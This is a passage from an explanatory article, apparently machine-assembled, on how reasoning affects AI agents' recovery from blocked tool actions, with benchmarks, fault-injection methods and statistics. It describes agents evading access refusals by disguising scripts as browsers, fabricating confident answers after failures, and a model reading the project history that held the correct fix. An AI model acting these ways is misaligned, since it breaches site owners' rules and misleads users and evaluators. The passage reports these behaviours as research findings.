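# How reasoning ability changes AI agents' recovery from blocked actions

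## What happens when an agent's action is blocked

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by choosing actions, reading their results and choosing again. Agents search the web, query databases, book travel and write software. In all of these jobs, some actions are blocked, meaning that they fail for reasons outside the agent. For example, a website may turn away automated visitors, a company may retire a tool, or a connection may drop. Recovery means reaching the original goal anyway, by a route that the rules allow.

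Many agents now run on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer or act. These models might recover better from blocked actions, since recovery seems to require rethinking what to do. This is hard to test because recovery draws on several different skills, and models that reason more usually differ from other models in other ways, such as size, age or training.

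### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, open a page or execute a command. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final message, which can take hundreds of calls for a single request.

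The model therefore learns about a failure by reading text that the harness has appended, as it learns about everything else in the task. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) write in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, "When the tool fails, nothing else happens." They use the term "decision step" for the first request that contains a failed result. At that point the model can repeat the call, change its arguments, call another tool or answer in text. If the tool returned a vague error, or none, the model can learn more only by making another call.

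### A running example

Suppose a user asks an agent for a table of a country's exports by trading partner and year. The agent finds the figures on the national statistics office's website and runs a script to scrape them from the page's code. The harness returns "403 Forbidden".

The number is an HTTP status code, which a web server attaches to every reply. According to MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a page in a standard reference for web developers, it means that the server understood the request and refused to process it. Logging in again makes no difference, and a program should expect the same request to fail again if it sends it unchanged. The agent now has roughly six options:

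- It can retry the same request.
- It can look for an official interface, a documented channel (usually an API) that the office offers to programs.
- It can fetch an archived copy of the page, which may be out of date.
- It can ask the user, who may have an account or be able to download the file by hand.
- It can stop and report truthfully that it could not get the figures.
- It can break the site's rules, for instance by disguising the script as a person's browser.

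The official interface and the archived copy are both forms of rerouting, which means pursuing the same goal by a different tool, source or method. The disguise is also rerouting, so rerouting alone does not count as recovery. Who may set such rules and how far they bind an agent are separate questions.

### Kinds of block

Some blocks are faults and others are refusals. A fault comes from something broken or missing, as when a request to a weather service times out. A refusal is a block that someone intended, such as a newspaper's paywall. Persistence is a sensible response to many faults, but after a refusal it can amount to unauthorized access.

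The returned text does not always show which of the two has occurred. MDN notes that server owners may send a 404, the code for a page that does not exist, to hide that a page exists, so a refusal can look exactly like a dead link. On the web, lasting blocks of either sort are known as access barriers. *AgentHeal* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, sorts them into nine families under four headings, which are moved or missing content, protection against bots, pages behind a user gate, and infrastructure failures or quota limits. Moved or missing content typically produces a 404 or 410. With protection against bots, the site usually returns a 403 or its robots.txt file (a public list of what automated visitors should not fetch) disallows the page. Under this scheme, the statistics office's 403 probably reflects a rule against scraping, although the code alone does not prove it.

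Blocks also differ in how long they last and whether they produce an error message. A ticket site that is overloaded on the morning of a big sale will work again in an hour, but a bus timetable that the company has deleted is gone permanently. A spreadsheet program that reports "file not found" has failed openly. A shop's database that returns yesterday's stock count with no error message has failed silently, because the result is well-formed but wrong.

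Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, combine these last two distinctions to define the four kinds of failure in their benchmark, ToolMaze. Their example of a silent failure is a negative stock count, which looks odd, but many silent failures look normal. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, created failures like these by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping one element from a list, while keeping the result's type and shape. In the trade example, the equivalent would be a page that loads normally and lists every trading partner except one.

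What an agent should do next depends on the kind of block. A retry is enough for a temporary failure, in ToolMaze's scheme, while a permanent one calls for another path, or for a clean stop if no other path exists. Woo and colleagues sort errors directly by the right response:

| Kind of error | Example | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | A dropped connection or a rate limit | Repeat the same call, if repeating it is safe |
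| Fixable | An edit fails because a required field is empty | Call again with the corrected value |
| Unrecoverable | A permission denial | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A missing file | Depends on the context |

Retrying an action that has side effects may be unsafe. For example, a payment that times out may still have gone through, so a second attempt may charge the customer twice.

The second row is a borderline case. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) separates internal errors, which come from the agent's own mistakes, from external ones, such as when a flight-booking service has no suitable flights and the agent must try another carrier. Only external errors are blocks. But if a service renames a parameter overnight, it will reject a call that was correct the day before, with a message that reads as though the agent had made a mistake.

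The third row also needs a qualification, because a permission denial makes the *call* unrecoverable but not necessarily the *goal*. An agent that stops at the 403 has given up too early if the statistics office publishes the same figures through an official interface, but stopping is correct if the office publishes them nowhere else.

### The steps of recovery

In the trade example, the agent has to notice that something went wrong, diagnose it, find another route, check that route, and then continue or stop.

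An agent first has to notice that its action was blocked. This seems easy when the result is "403 Forbidden", but it is harder if the agent's script catches the error and writes an empty table, and harder still when the failure is silent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces invented answers to this first step, when the agent accepts bad data before it has retried anything. In those experiments, agents recovered correctly in 19–68% of cases, and 6–26% of the runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication.

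Diagnosis means working out what kind of block this is and how far it extends, such as whether the office refuses all visitors or only scripts, and whether the refusal covers one page or the whole site. This determines which of the six options make sense. For example, a retry is reasonable if the server is overloaded but is unlikely to get past a rule.

To find a route, the agent has to recall or search for another source of the same thing. It might read the office's developer pages or look for an archive. It then has to check whether the new source answers the original question, since an archived page may lack the latest year, and an interface may report goods and services together when the user wanted goods alone. It also has to check whether it is allowed to use the route.

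Last, the agent either continues with the task or stops. Abstention means truthfully saying that the task cannot be done, or asking the user for help. An agent can misjudge when to abstain: it may give up while there is still a good way to complete the task, or keep trying when there is none.

Kraishan argues for treating steps such as noticing a problem and finding a way around it separately. An ordinary benchmark records the same failure whether the agent missed the problem or noticed it but found no way around it, though the two need different fixes. Researchers who study human operators of automated machinery have long examined failing to notice a malfunction separately from failing to respond to it. Researchers score these steps in agents in several ways, and the scoring method affects what the scores mean.

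### Reasoning models and reasoning effort

An instruct model answers or acts almost immediately, while a reasoning model from the same family first writes out a long chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to do this mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that earned a high reward.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives an unusually full account of the method. The company started from an ordinary base model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required tags; nothing in the reward judged the reasoning itself. The training algorithm then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the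 other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes an attempt more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, then each right attempt has an $A_i$ of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6 (ignoring the format reward), so training strongly reinforces rare successes.

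During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. It began to check its work, reconsider steps and try alternative approaches, though DeepSeek-AI had not explicitly taught it to do so. At one point it began using the word "wait" much more often. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through further stages that made its reasoning readable and its answers more useful in general.

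These habits resemble what recovery requires, and they are the main reason to expect reasoning models to be good at it. But a mathematics problem doesn't change while the model works on it, and the model learns to catch only its own errors. Such problems include nothing like a website that starts refusing requests or a tool that returns a wrong number with no sign of an error.

Many reasoning models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before each answer or action. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models lists levels from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them. Several of the company's models can also think between tool calls. This lets them reason about a blocked action after the error arrives, which a model that could think only at the start of a task could not do.

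The effort setting changes how an agent acts as well as how long it thinks. In *Effort*, a documentation page for its Claude models, Anthropic calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and says that lower effort also brings fewer and terser tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the company's coding agent reads more files and runs more tests before it comes back to the user at higher effort, while at lower effort it tends to ask for more context instead. In the trade example, turning effort down might therefore move the agent from "look for an official interface" to "ask the user" without making its judgement of the 403 any worse. Researchers also can't always compare thinking with no thinking, because some recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, reject requests to turn thinking off.

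### Why longer thinking might help, and why it might not

In the example, a model that can reason before its next action can recall that a 403 means the server refused the request, list other sources of trade figures, compare them, and revise a plan that depended on the blocked page. A model that acts immediately has to get all of this right in a single step.

Experiments on general agent tasks give the argument some support. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) deleted all the reasoning that the model Kimi-K3 produced as it worked. The share of software repairs it completed on one benchmark fell from 89.0% to 73.0%, and its success rate on a set of general tool-use tasks fell from 65.0% to 56.0%. Averaged over four benchmarks, success rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort. Max effort brought no further measurable gain, although the model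 wrote much more. These figures cover whole tasks, most of which need not involve a block, so they are only indirect evidence about recovery.

The case against longer reasoning is that a chain of thought builds on the model's diagnosis of the error, so if the diagnosis is wrong, more thought elaborates the wrong plan. An agent that mistakes a 403 error for a technical defect in its own request may reason competently from there to a script that passes for a browser. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) identifies diagnosis as the main bottleneck in a benchmark of unreliable tools. After the first failed call, agents retried the same tool in 44–76% of cases, depending on the model, and stopped at once in fewer than 12%. Agents can also retry too little. When Woo and colleagues gave six open models a temporary error, for which a retry was the right response, five of them repeated the call in at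 most 37% of cases. Longer reasoning corrects either problem only if it changes the model's view of what went wrong.

An agent that reasons may also fail to recognize when to stop. When Zeng and colleagues cut off network access during software tasks, agents often kept retrying installations and looking for other ways to reach resources that were no longer available. The researchers used a second model to flag wasted effort, but it classified many of these retries as reasonable at the time, even though further attempts were unlikely to change the outcome.

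## How recovery is measured, and how the effect of reasoning is isolated

Researchers study recovery by blocking agents' actions on purpose, so that every agent faces the same obstacles and the researchers know whether a way around them exists. Real blocks come and go, so two agents that visit the same site an hour apart may face different obstacles, and nobody knows for certain whether a way around them existed. To learn what reasoning contributes, researchers also need to compare agents that differ as little as possible except in how much they reason.

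### Fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure in a system to see how it responds. Engineers have long done this to hardware and software. Netflix extended the idea to its live services with a set of programs called the Simian Army, and the practice became known as chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applied it to language-model agents. The method works for refusals as well as faults.

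For the trade-statistics example, a test could go like this:

1. Start with a task that agents can complete. The experimenters build a copy of the statistics office's website and check that the figures are there to find.
2. Put a layer of software between the agent and its tools. By default it passes every call through unchanged.
3. Break one thing at a chosen point. The page with the figures returns a 403 on every request, and everything else works.
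4. Decide which routes remain. In one version of the task the official interface supplies the same figures, and in another nothing does.
5. Score what the agent does next, and compare it with the same task without the block.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built a layer of this kind for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It can return an error, delay or withhold a reply, or alter the reply's content. It also has a setting that changes nothing, which let them check that the layer did not itself worsen agents' performance.

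The third step is difficult because agents take different paths and some never call the broken tool. To handle this, Wang and colleagues disabled whichever relevant function the agent tried first in *Hell or High Water*. Zhu and colleagues grouped interchangeable tools, broke the first one the agent called and left the rest of its group working. For a given task, every model received the same prewritten error.

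Other experiments inject faults at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed probability of 0.2. Random injection is simple, but an agent that makes more calls will usually encounter more faults. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, the larger of two models encountered 4.6 faults per run on average and the smaller one 3.9. Such differences could distort a study of reasoning, since models often make more calls when they reason more.

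The fourth step requires proof that a second route exists. Wang and colleagues started from database queries that contained a smaller query. An agent could answer the resulting question with one function that ran the whole query, or with a chain of functions that ran the inner query first and passed its result on. The two routes shared no functions, so the agent could still reach the answer when the single function was disabled. This gave them 830 test questions and a library of 4,450 functions to search. Zhu and colleagues started from the routes instead. They laid out the possible sequences of tool calls, listed every valid path, and then had a language model write a user request to fit.

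A good test also includes tasks in which a blocked action has no alternative. Zhu and colleagues' simplest tasks have only one path, so a permanent failure on it makes them impossible to complete. *AgentHeal* presents three versions of each request in its simulated web: one with no barrier, one with a barrier and a legitimate alternative, and one with a barrier and no alternative.

The result depends on which faults the experimenters inject. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix on problem reports for 1,774 open-source MCP projects. Permanent failures with an explicit error made up 66% of the mix, and wrong results with no error message made up 19%. With these faults, average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But people tend to report problems that persist, and only 9 of the 1,905 faults that agents encountered were temporary or intermittent. The fall in scores is therefore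 evidence about lasting failures, and an agent that is good at retrying would have had little chance to show it.

### Why ordinary web benchmarks do not measure recovery

WebArena runs working copies of websites on the researchers' own servers, and Mind2Web takes its tasks from real websites. Both test whether an agent can navigate pages it can reach. According to a comparison in *AgentHeal*, neither includes lasting blocks or alternative sources, and neither scores compliance with access rules. CAP, a benchmark of tasks that span several sites, left out websites with access barriers so that every task would be solvable.

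Leaving out blocked pages makes sense for a test of navigation, where they would only add noise. But an agent could get a perfect score on such a benchmark and still not know how to respond to a 403 error. Running the same tasks on the live web does not solve the problem, because a failure gets the same score whether the agent navigated badly or met a block that no agent could have legitimately got round.

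### Scoring what follows a block

Six measures cover most of what researchers want to know. The definitions below are the general forms, and individual benchmarks vary them.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Success under a block | Share of blocked tasks that the agent completes by an allowed route |
| Share of success retained | Success under a block divided by success on the same tasks without one |
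| Recovery rate | Share of solvable runs that reach the goal, counting only runs in which the agent met the block |
| Violation rate | Share of runs with at least one forbidden action |
| Correct abstention | Share of tasks with no allowed route on which the agent truthfully stops or asks for help |
| Added cost | Extra steps, tokens or time compared with an unblocked run or with the shortest possible recovery |

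The first two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models A and B each attempt 100 tasks, first unblocked and then with a block that leaves an allowed way around it. A solves 90 unblocked and 54 blocked, while B solves 70 unblocked and 49 blocked. A solves more tasks under a block, but it keeps only 54/90 = 60% of its unblocked success, while B keeps 49/70 = 70%. A is the better choice for a user who wants the most tasks finished. The percentages are more useful to a researcher who wants to know how much harm a block does, since A's lead under a block comes entirely from being better at the tasks in the first place.

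Now suppose 9 of A's 54 successes broke a rule, for instance by disguising a script as a person's browser, and none of B's did. Without those 9, A's score falls to 45 and its share retained to 50%, so B is ahead on both measures.

The reversal in the first half of this example also occurs in real data. In *Hell or High Water*, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 71.4% to 41.1% when its first function failed, and GPT-4o's fell from 60.5% to 38.4%. Gemini succeeded more often in both conditions, but GPT-4o kept a larger share of its original success rate (about 63%, compared with about 58% for Gemini).

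The share retained has weaknesses. A poor model that solves 10 tasks unblocked and 9 blocked retains 90%, so a high share doesn't show that a model performs well. The ratio can also exceed 100% by luck, so Rabanser and colleagues cap it at 100%. Some correction for the baseline is still necessary. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B finished 91.1% of its runs under faults and the smaller gpt-oss-20B finished 95.6%. Without faults, they finished 96.9% and 99.1%. About half of the gap under faults was therefore present without them, and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance.

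*AgentHeal* counts a run that breaks an access rule as a failure, as in the invented example. Rabanser and colleagues instead report violations separately from their overall reliability score, because a rare but serious violation would barely change an average. Counting violations as failures stops an agent from raising its score by breaking rules, but it treats ignoring a robots.txt file the same as logging in with a leaked password.

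The recovery rate leaves out runs in which the agent never met the block, because an agent can avoid a fault without recovering from anything. In one of Iannillo and colleagues' runs, an agent did a series of unit conversions from memory instead of using a tool, and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. No fault took effect in 12% of the runs that were meant to have one. Excluding those runs raised the measured drop in task scores from 60% to 67%.

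Recovery rates from different benchmarks are rarely comparable. Zhu and colleagues count an agent as recovered if it retries a temporary failure successfully, uses another valid path or stops when no path exists, whether or not it completes the task. For example, an agent that finds a working substitute but then fails the task because of an unrelated mistake still counts as recovered.

An agent that always gives up would score 100% on correct abstention, so a test should mix solvable and unsolvable tasks and count giving up on a solvable one as an error.

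For added cost, Zhu and colleagues compare the number of tool calls an agent makes after the first faulty result, $c$, with the smallest number that would have been enough, $c^*$. For a run that succeeds, the cost is

$$C = 1 - \frac{c^*}{\max(c, c^*)}$$

and for a run that fails it is 1. An agent that needed 4 calls and made 10 has a cost of 0.6. Since all failures cost the same, this measure does not reward an agent for failing quickly, although the user would probably prefer 3 useless calls to 30. Kraishan instead counts the steps beyond what the same model takes on the same task without a fault.

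### Comparing unblocked runs with each other

An agent given the same task twice may do different things, even if nothing goes wrong. A difference between a blocked run and an unblocked one may therefore have nothing to do with the block.

Kraishan scored recovery by whether a blocked run ended in the same state as an unblocked run by the same model. Even pairs of unblocked runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline for judging blocked runs. If blocked runs matched their reference 60% of the time, the block would have done almost no measurable harm, even though 40% of the runs didn't match.

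An agent's score can vary between runs even when the random sampling of words is turned off. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and substantial variation remained at a temperature of 0, the least random setting. They warn that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested many agent configurations on four tasks. Repeating the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variation in scores, and differences between configurations accounted for the other 46.1%.

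The remedy is to run every task several times in every condition. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways to summarize repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If an agent has a 60% chance of recovering each time, and the attempts are independent, its pass@3 is 94% and its pass^3 is 22%. Pass^k is more relevant to someone who plans to leave the agent unattended.

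### Four ways to study reasoning

Once researchers can measure recovery, they can vary how much an agent reasons and see what changes. There are four common designs.

| Design | What stays the same | What may differ besides reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on and off in one model | The model, the tasks and the harness | The number of actions; some reasoning may continue in the "off" mode |
| Effort sweep in one model | The model, the tasks and the harness | The number and kind of tool calls, and the length of answers |
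| Matched siblings | The base model, the tasks and the harness | Everything in the later training |
| Ranking of different models | The tasks and usually the harness | Size, age, training data and developer |

Switching a model's thinking on and off comes closest to changing reasoning alone. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), a study of emotional support by chatbots, first compared reasoning models with different chat models and concluded that training for reasoning made models worse at "warm restraint". It retracted that claim after 11 comparisons that switched thinking on and off within the same models showed no effect.

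Turning thinking off does not always stop a model from reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to Qwen3-8B, which can run with thinking on or off. With thinking off, it still wrote about 4,060 tokens per answer, compared with about 1,730 for an ordinary instruct model of similar size, and used words such as "wait" while correcting itself. To check the cause, they trained one version of a base model on thinking examples, another on direct answers, and a third on a mixture. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the mixed version with thinking off scored 77%, while the version trained only on direct answers scored 53% and wrote about a seventh as much.

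In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) took models that can run with thinking on or off and trained them further with thinking off. This improved the models' mathematics, but it also shifted their internal activity towards the pattern typical of thinking. Reversing the shift removed much of the improvement, and they estimate that 42–79% of the gain depended on it. If the same happens in agents, comparing them with thinking on and off will understate what reasoning contributes, because they reason to some degree in both modes.

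Turning reasoning off can also change how many actions an agent takes. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) looked at tasks that GPT-5.6-luna could solve at every setting. On one group of these tasks, the model averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. A test that stops agents after 15 calls would therefore penalize an agent with reasoning off for being slow, even if it would have recovered eventually.

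An effort sweep runs the same model at several effort levels, as *ScrambleToolBench* does with agents whose tools change unexpectedly. This shows what a user gets by raising the effort setting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because effort also changes how an agent acts. Zeng and colleagues found that as effort rose, agents could spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from what they already had, and more on gathering information, interpreting it, checking their work and recovering from errors.

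In a set of software repairs that Sun and colleagues studied, the files given to the agent included the project's history, which could contain the correct fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Part of the apparent improvement in problem-solving may have come from looking up the answer more often. Extra effort could similarly raise the success rate in a recovery test by leading agents to use routes that the rules forbid, which is a reason to record violations at every effort level.

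According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, requests that only process a tool result can skip thinking, even at the highest effort levels. The first request after a 403 is one of these, so a run labelled "max effort" may include no thinking when the agent decides how to respond to the block. Researchers need to check whether the agent reasoned at that point before they attribute its decision to reasoning.

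An effort sweep also needs tasks of suitable difficulty. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports identical scores at all five effort levels on two programming tasks. The model already scored as high as the tasks allowed at its default setting, so the result is not evidence that effort makes no difference.

Matched siblings are two models that a developer trained from the same base, one to reason and one to answer directly. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compares OLMo 3.1 32B Think with OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct on logic problems. Kraishan applied the design to fault injection with three pairs, although one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, is really an on–off comparison. Siblings avoid leakage because the instruct model has no thinking mode to leak from. However, the developer may have given the two models different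 examples, rewards and amounts of practice with tools. If the reasoning sibling recovers more often, any of these differences could be the cause.

Researchers can remove most of these differences by training the sibling models themselves. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) trained two versions of one model to use tools, with the same data, rewards and other settings, except that one version had to write out its reasoning before acting. That version became considerably more prone to hallucinate about tools. This is much stronger evidence about reasoning than a comparison of released models, but the experiment used a small model, did not measure recovery, and would be hard to repeat with a leading commercial model.

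Ranking different models is the weakest way to isolate the effect of reasoning. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from early ones such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that those that reasoned were generally more reliable. But the oldest models do not reason and most of the newest do, so the pattern could reflect two years of general progress. Rankings are still the best guide to which model to use today, because a user chooses a whole model and doesn't need to know which part of its training made it good.

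### When a difference is too small to interpret

Even a well-matched comparison can be inconclusive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reasoning model and its instruct sibling attempt the same 200 blocked tasks. Only the reasoning model recovers on 25 tasks, only its sibling recovers on 15, and on the other 160 they either both recover or both fail.

The tasks on which the two agree do not affect the difference between their recovery rates. That difference is $(25 - 15)/200 = 0.05$, or 5 percentage points in favour of the reasoning model. The standard error, which measures how much the figure would vary with a different sample of tasks, is

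$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{25 + 15 - (25 - 15)^2/200}}{200} \approx 0.031$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly −1 to +11 points. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, gives a probability of about 15% for a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 if each of the 40 tasks were equally likely to favour either model.

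The test is therefore inconclusive. Reasoning may have made no difference or done slight harm, but it may also have raised the recovery rate by 10 points, which would matter a great deal in practice, so it would be a mistake to report that reasoning "does not help". The experimenters would need about 625 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at these rates. They would need more if they reused tasks, because 50 tasks with four different faults each give less information than 200 separate tasks.

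In "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", Iannillo and colleagues found no advantage for the larger model, but they note that they cannot rule one out. Their best estimate of the effect of model size on the share of success retained is almost zero, at −0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to +0.37, on a scale where 1 means that a model keeps all of its unblocked score.

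## Noticing a failure and changing course

Noticing a failure and acting on it are separate steps of recovery. Reasoning appears to affect them differently, but studies have produced conflicting results on whether it makes agents notice failures more or less often.

### A broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of silent failures. Five language models received 300 short arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with the output of a broken calculator that changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it, and their accuracy was as much as 47% lower than without a calculator.

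Accuracy improved when the models were given a short disclaimer saying that the tool could give incorrect answers and that they should verify its output. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4's rose from 86% to 89%.

The researchers then simplified the task, asking the models only to accept or reject each output. Writing out reasoning first did not reliably help. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 79% to 70% when it did so. Most mistakes after reasoning were correct outputs that the models rejected because they had miscopied the equation while working through it. In a simulation of a household robot, reasoning made GPT-4o better at spotting moves that would fail, raising its F1 score (which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms) from 43 to 57, but no better at spotting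 misidentified objects.

These models judged one result at a time, and they reasoned only because they were prompted to. An agent in the middle of a task also has to keep track of a plan, and nobody asks it whether the last result was right.

### Kraishan's experiment

Kraishan tested agents in that position on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that simulates file systems, trading accounts, booking services and cars with ordinary Python programs. In each task, a user makes a series of requests, typically five, and the agent can make up to 15 tool calls.

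Each faulted trial contained one of four faults: a call timed out, a tool disappeared, a parameter appeared to have a new name, or a call silently returned a corrupted value. A fifth condition had no fault.

Kraishan tested six models in three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. Each model attempted every task twice in each condition, for 240 trials per model. The Claude pair then repeated the whole set with an extra instruction in the prompt, bringing the total to 1,920 trials. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never took effect, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool.

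A separate language model scored noticing from one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next. It classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without being told whether the trial contained a fault. Kraishan also coded a sample of 92 trials by hand and agreed with the model on 85.9% of them. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A finer scheme, which tried to separate agents that acknowledged an anomaly from agents that explained it away, had a kappa of only 0.47, so Kraishan dropped it.

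An agent counted as replanning if its first action after the fault used a different tool or different arguments from the failed action.

Recovery depended on the state of the simulated environment at the end of the trial. Let $S_a$ be the set of values there after the faulted run, and $S_c$ the same values after a clean run by the same model on the same task. The agreement between them is

$$A(S_a, S_c) = \frac{|\{f \in S_c : S_a[f] = S_c[f]\}|}{|S_c|}$$

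where $f$ stands for one field, such as an account balance or a list of bookings. The agent recovered only if $A = 1$. A run that matches its clean counterpart on four fields out of five has an agreement of 0.8 and counts as a failure.

Comparing each model's faulted run with its own clean run avoids penalizing weak models for tasks they could never do. Oddly, it also counts a faulted run as recovered if it ends in the same *wrong* state as the clean run.

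### Open errors and silent ones

| Condition | Noticed | Same end state as a clean run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | +0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | +0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | +1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | +1.85 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | +0.56 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the open errors and 58.8% of the silent ones. The three kinds of open error call for different responses, yet agents noticed them at almost the same rate, which suggests that the agents were reacting to the error message itself. Timing does not explain the gap between open and silent errors, because timeouts and silent corruption both occurred at a median of step 2.

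The 26.8% in the top row is a false-alarm rate, the share of clean trials in which agents reported a problem with a call that had worked. Some of the 58.8% must therefore be luck. If agents raise false alarms equally often about good and bad results, they really detected about (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8), or 44%, of silent failures. The same correction gives a detection rate of about 88% for open errors.

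Many of the silent errors were detectable in principle. For example, a fuel reading might exceed the tank's capacity, or a list might be shorter than it was a moment earlier. To catch such errors, the agent has to compare a result with something it already knows. In the trade-statistics example, an agent that receives a table with one partner missing would need to remember that the country trades with that partner, or notice that the rows do not add up to the published total.

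### What differed between reasoning models and their siblings

Kraishan then compared each reasoning model with its sibling on the same tasks and faults. In the table below, the reasoning model's rate comes first in each cell, and the difference in percentage points is in brackets.

| Family | Noticed | Changed plan | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.0% / 88.2% (−6.2) | 75.2% / 70.8% (+4.3) | 66.5% / 68.3% (−1.9) |
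| DeepSeek | 78.6% / 82.5% (−4.0) | 74.6% / 65.9% (+8.7) | 38.9% / 42.1% (−3.2) |
| Qwen | 67.5% / 84.0% (−16.6) | 92.6% / 74.8% (+17.8) | 44.2% / 46.6% (−2.5) |
| All 450 pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

Across the three families, reasoning models noticed fewer problems, changed their next action more often and recovered about as often. The 95% intervals for the pooled differences exclude zero for noticing (−14.3 to −5.3) and for changing the next action (+5.6 to +15.7).

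The evidence is weaker within individual model families. Only Qwen shows both differences reliably. Claude's drop in noticing is statistically significant when Kraishan compares matched trials, but not in an analysis of all its faulted trials. DeepSeek's differences could both be due to chance.

The pooled interval for reasoning's effect on recovery runs from −9.3 to +4.5 points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely in these tasks, but the data are consistent with either a gain of 4 points or a loss of 9.

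### Why most faults barely affected recovery

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%, compared with the 63.3% agreement between two clean runs. This is because retrying could not bring the tool back, while the other three faults each occurred once and then cleared. After a timeout, the agent could make the same call again and it would succeed. After the parameter error, the original name worked again. Silent corruption changed what the agent read but not the environment itself.

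A tool was missing in 273 of the 1,310 faulted trials that Kraishan analysed, or about a fifth. In the other trials, the agent did not need to find another approach. The recovery figures therefore mostly show whether an agent kept track of its task after a brief interruption, and they provide little evidence about how reasoning affects the search for an alternative.

The recovery score also misses much of the damage from silent corruption. Suppose a user asks for an account balance and the agent reports a corrupted figure. The account is unchanged, so the run can count as recovered even though the user has the wrong number.

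Chance variation also makes small effects hard to see. Two clean runs, in which nothing had gone wrong, ended in the same state 84.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking, but 41.7% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 with thinking.

This may be part of why noticing seemed to matter so little. Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials where they noticed a problem and 55.7% of trials where they did not. That comparison mixes easy faults with hard ones, and silent corruption was the least noticed fault and one of the least disruptive. Among trials with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. The ratio fell to about 1.3, and was no longer statistically significant, once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models.

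### How much the sibling comparison can show

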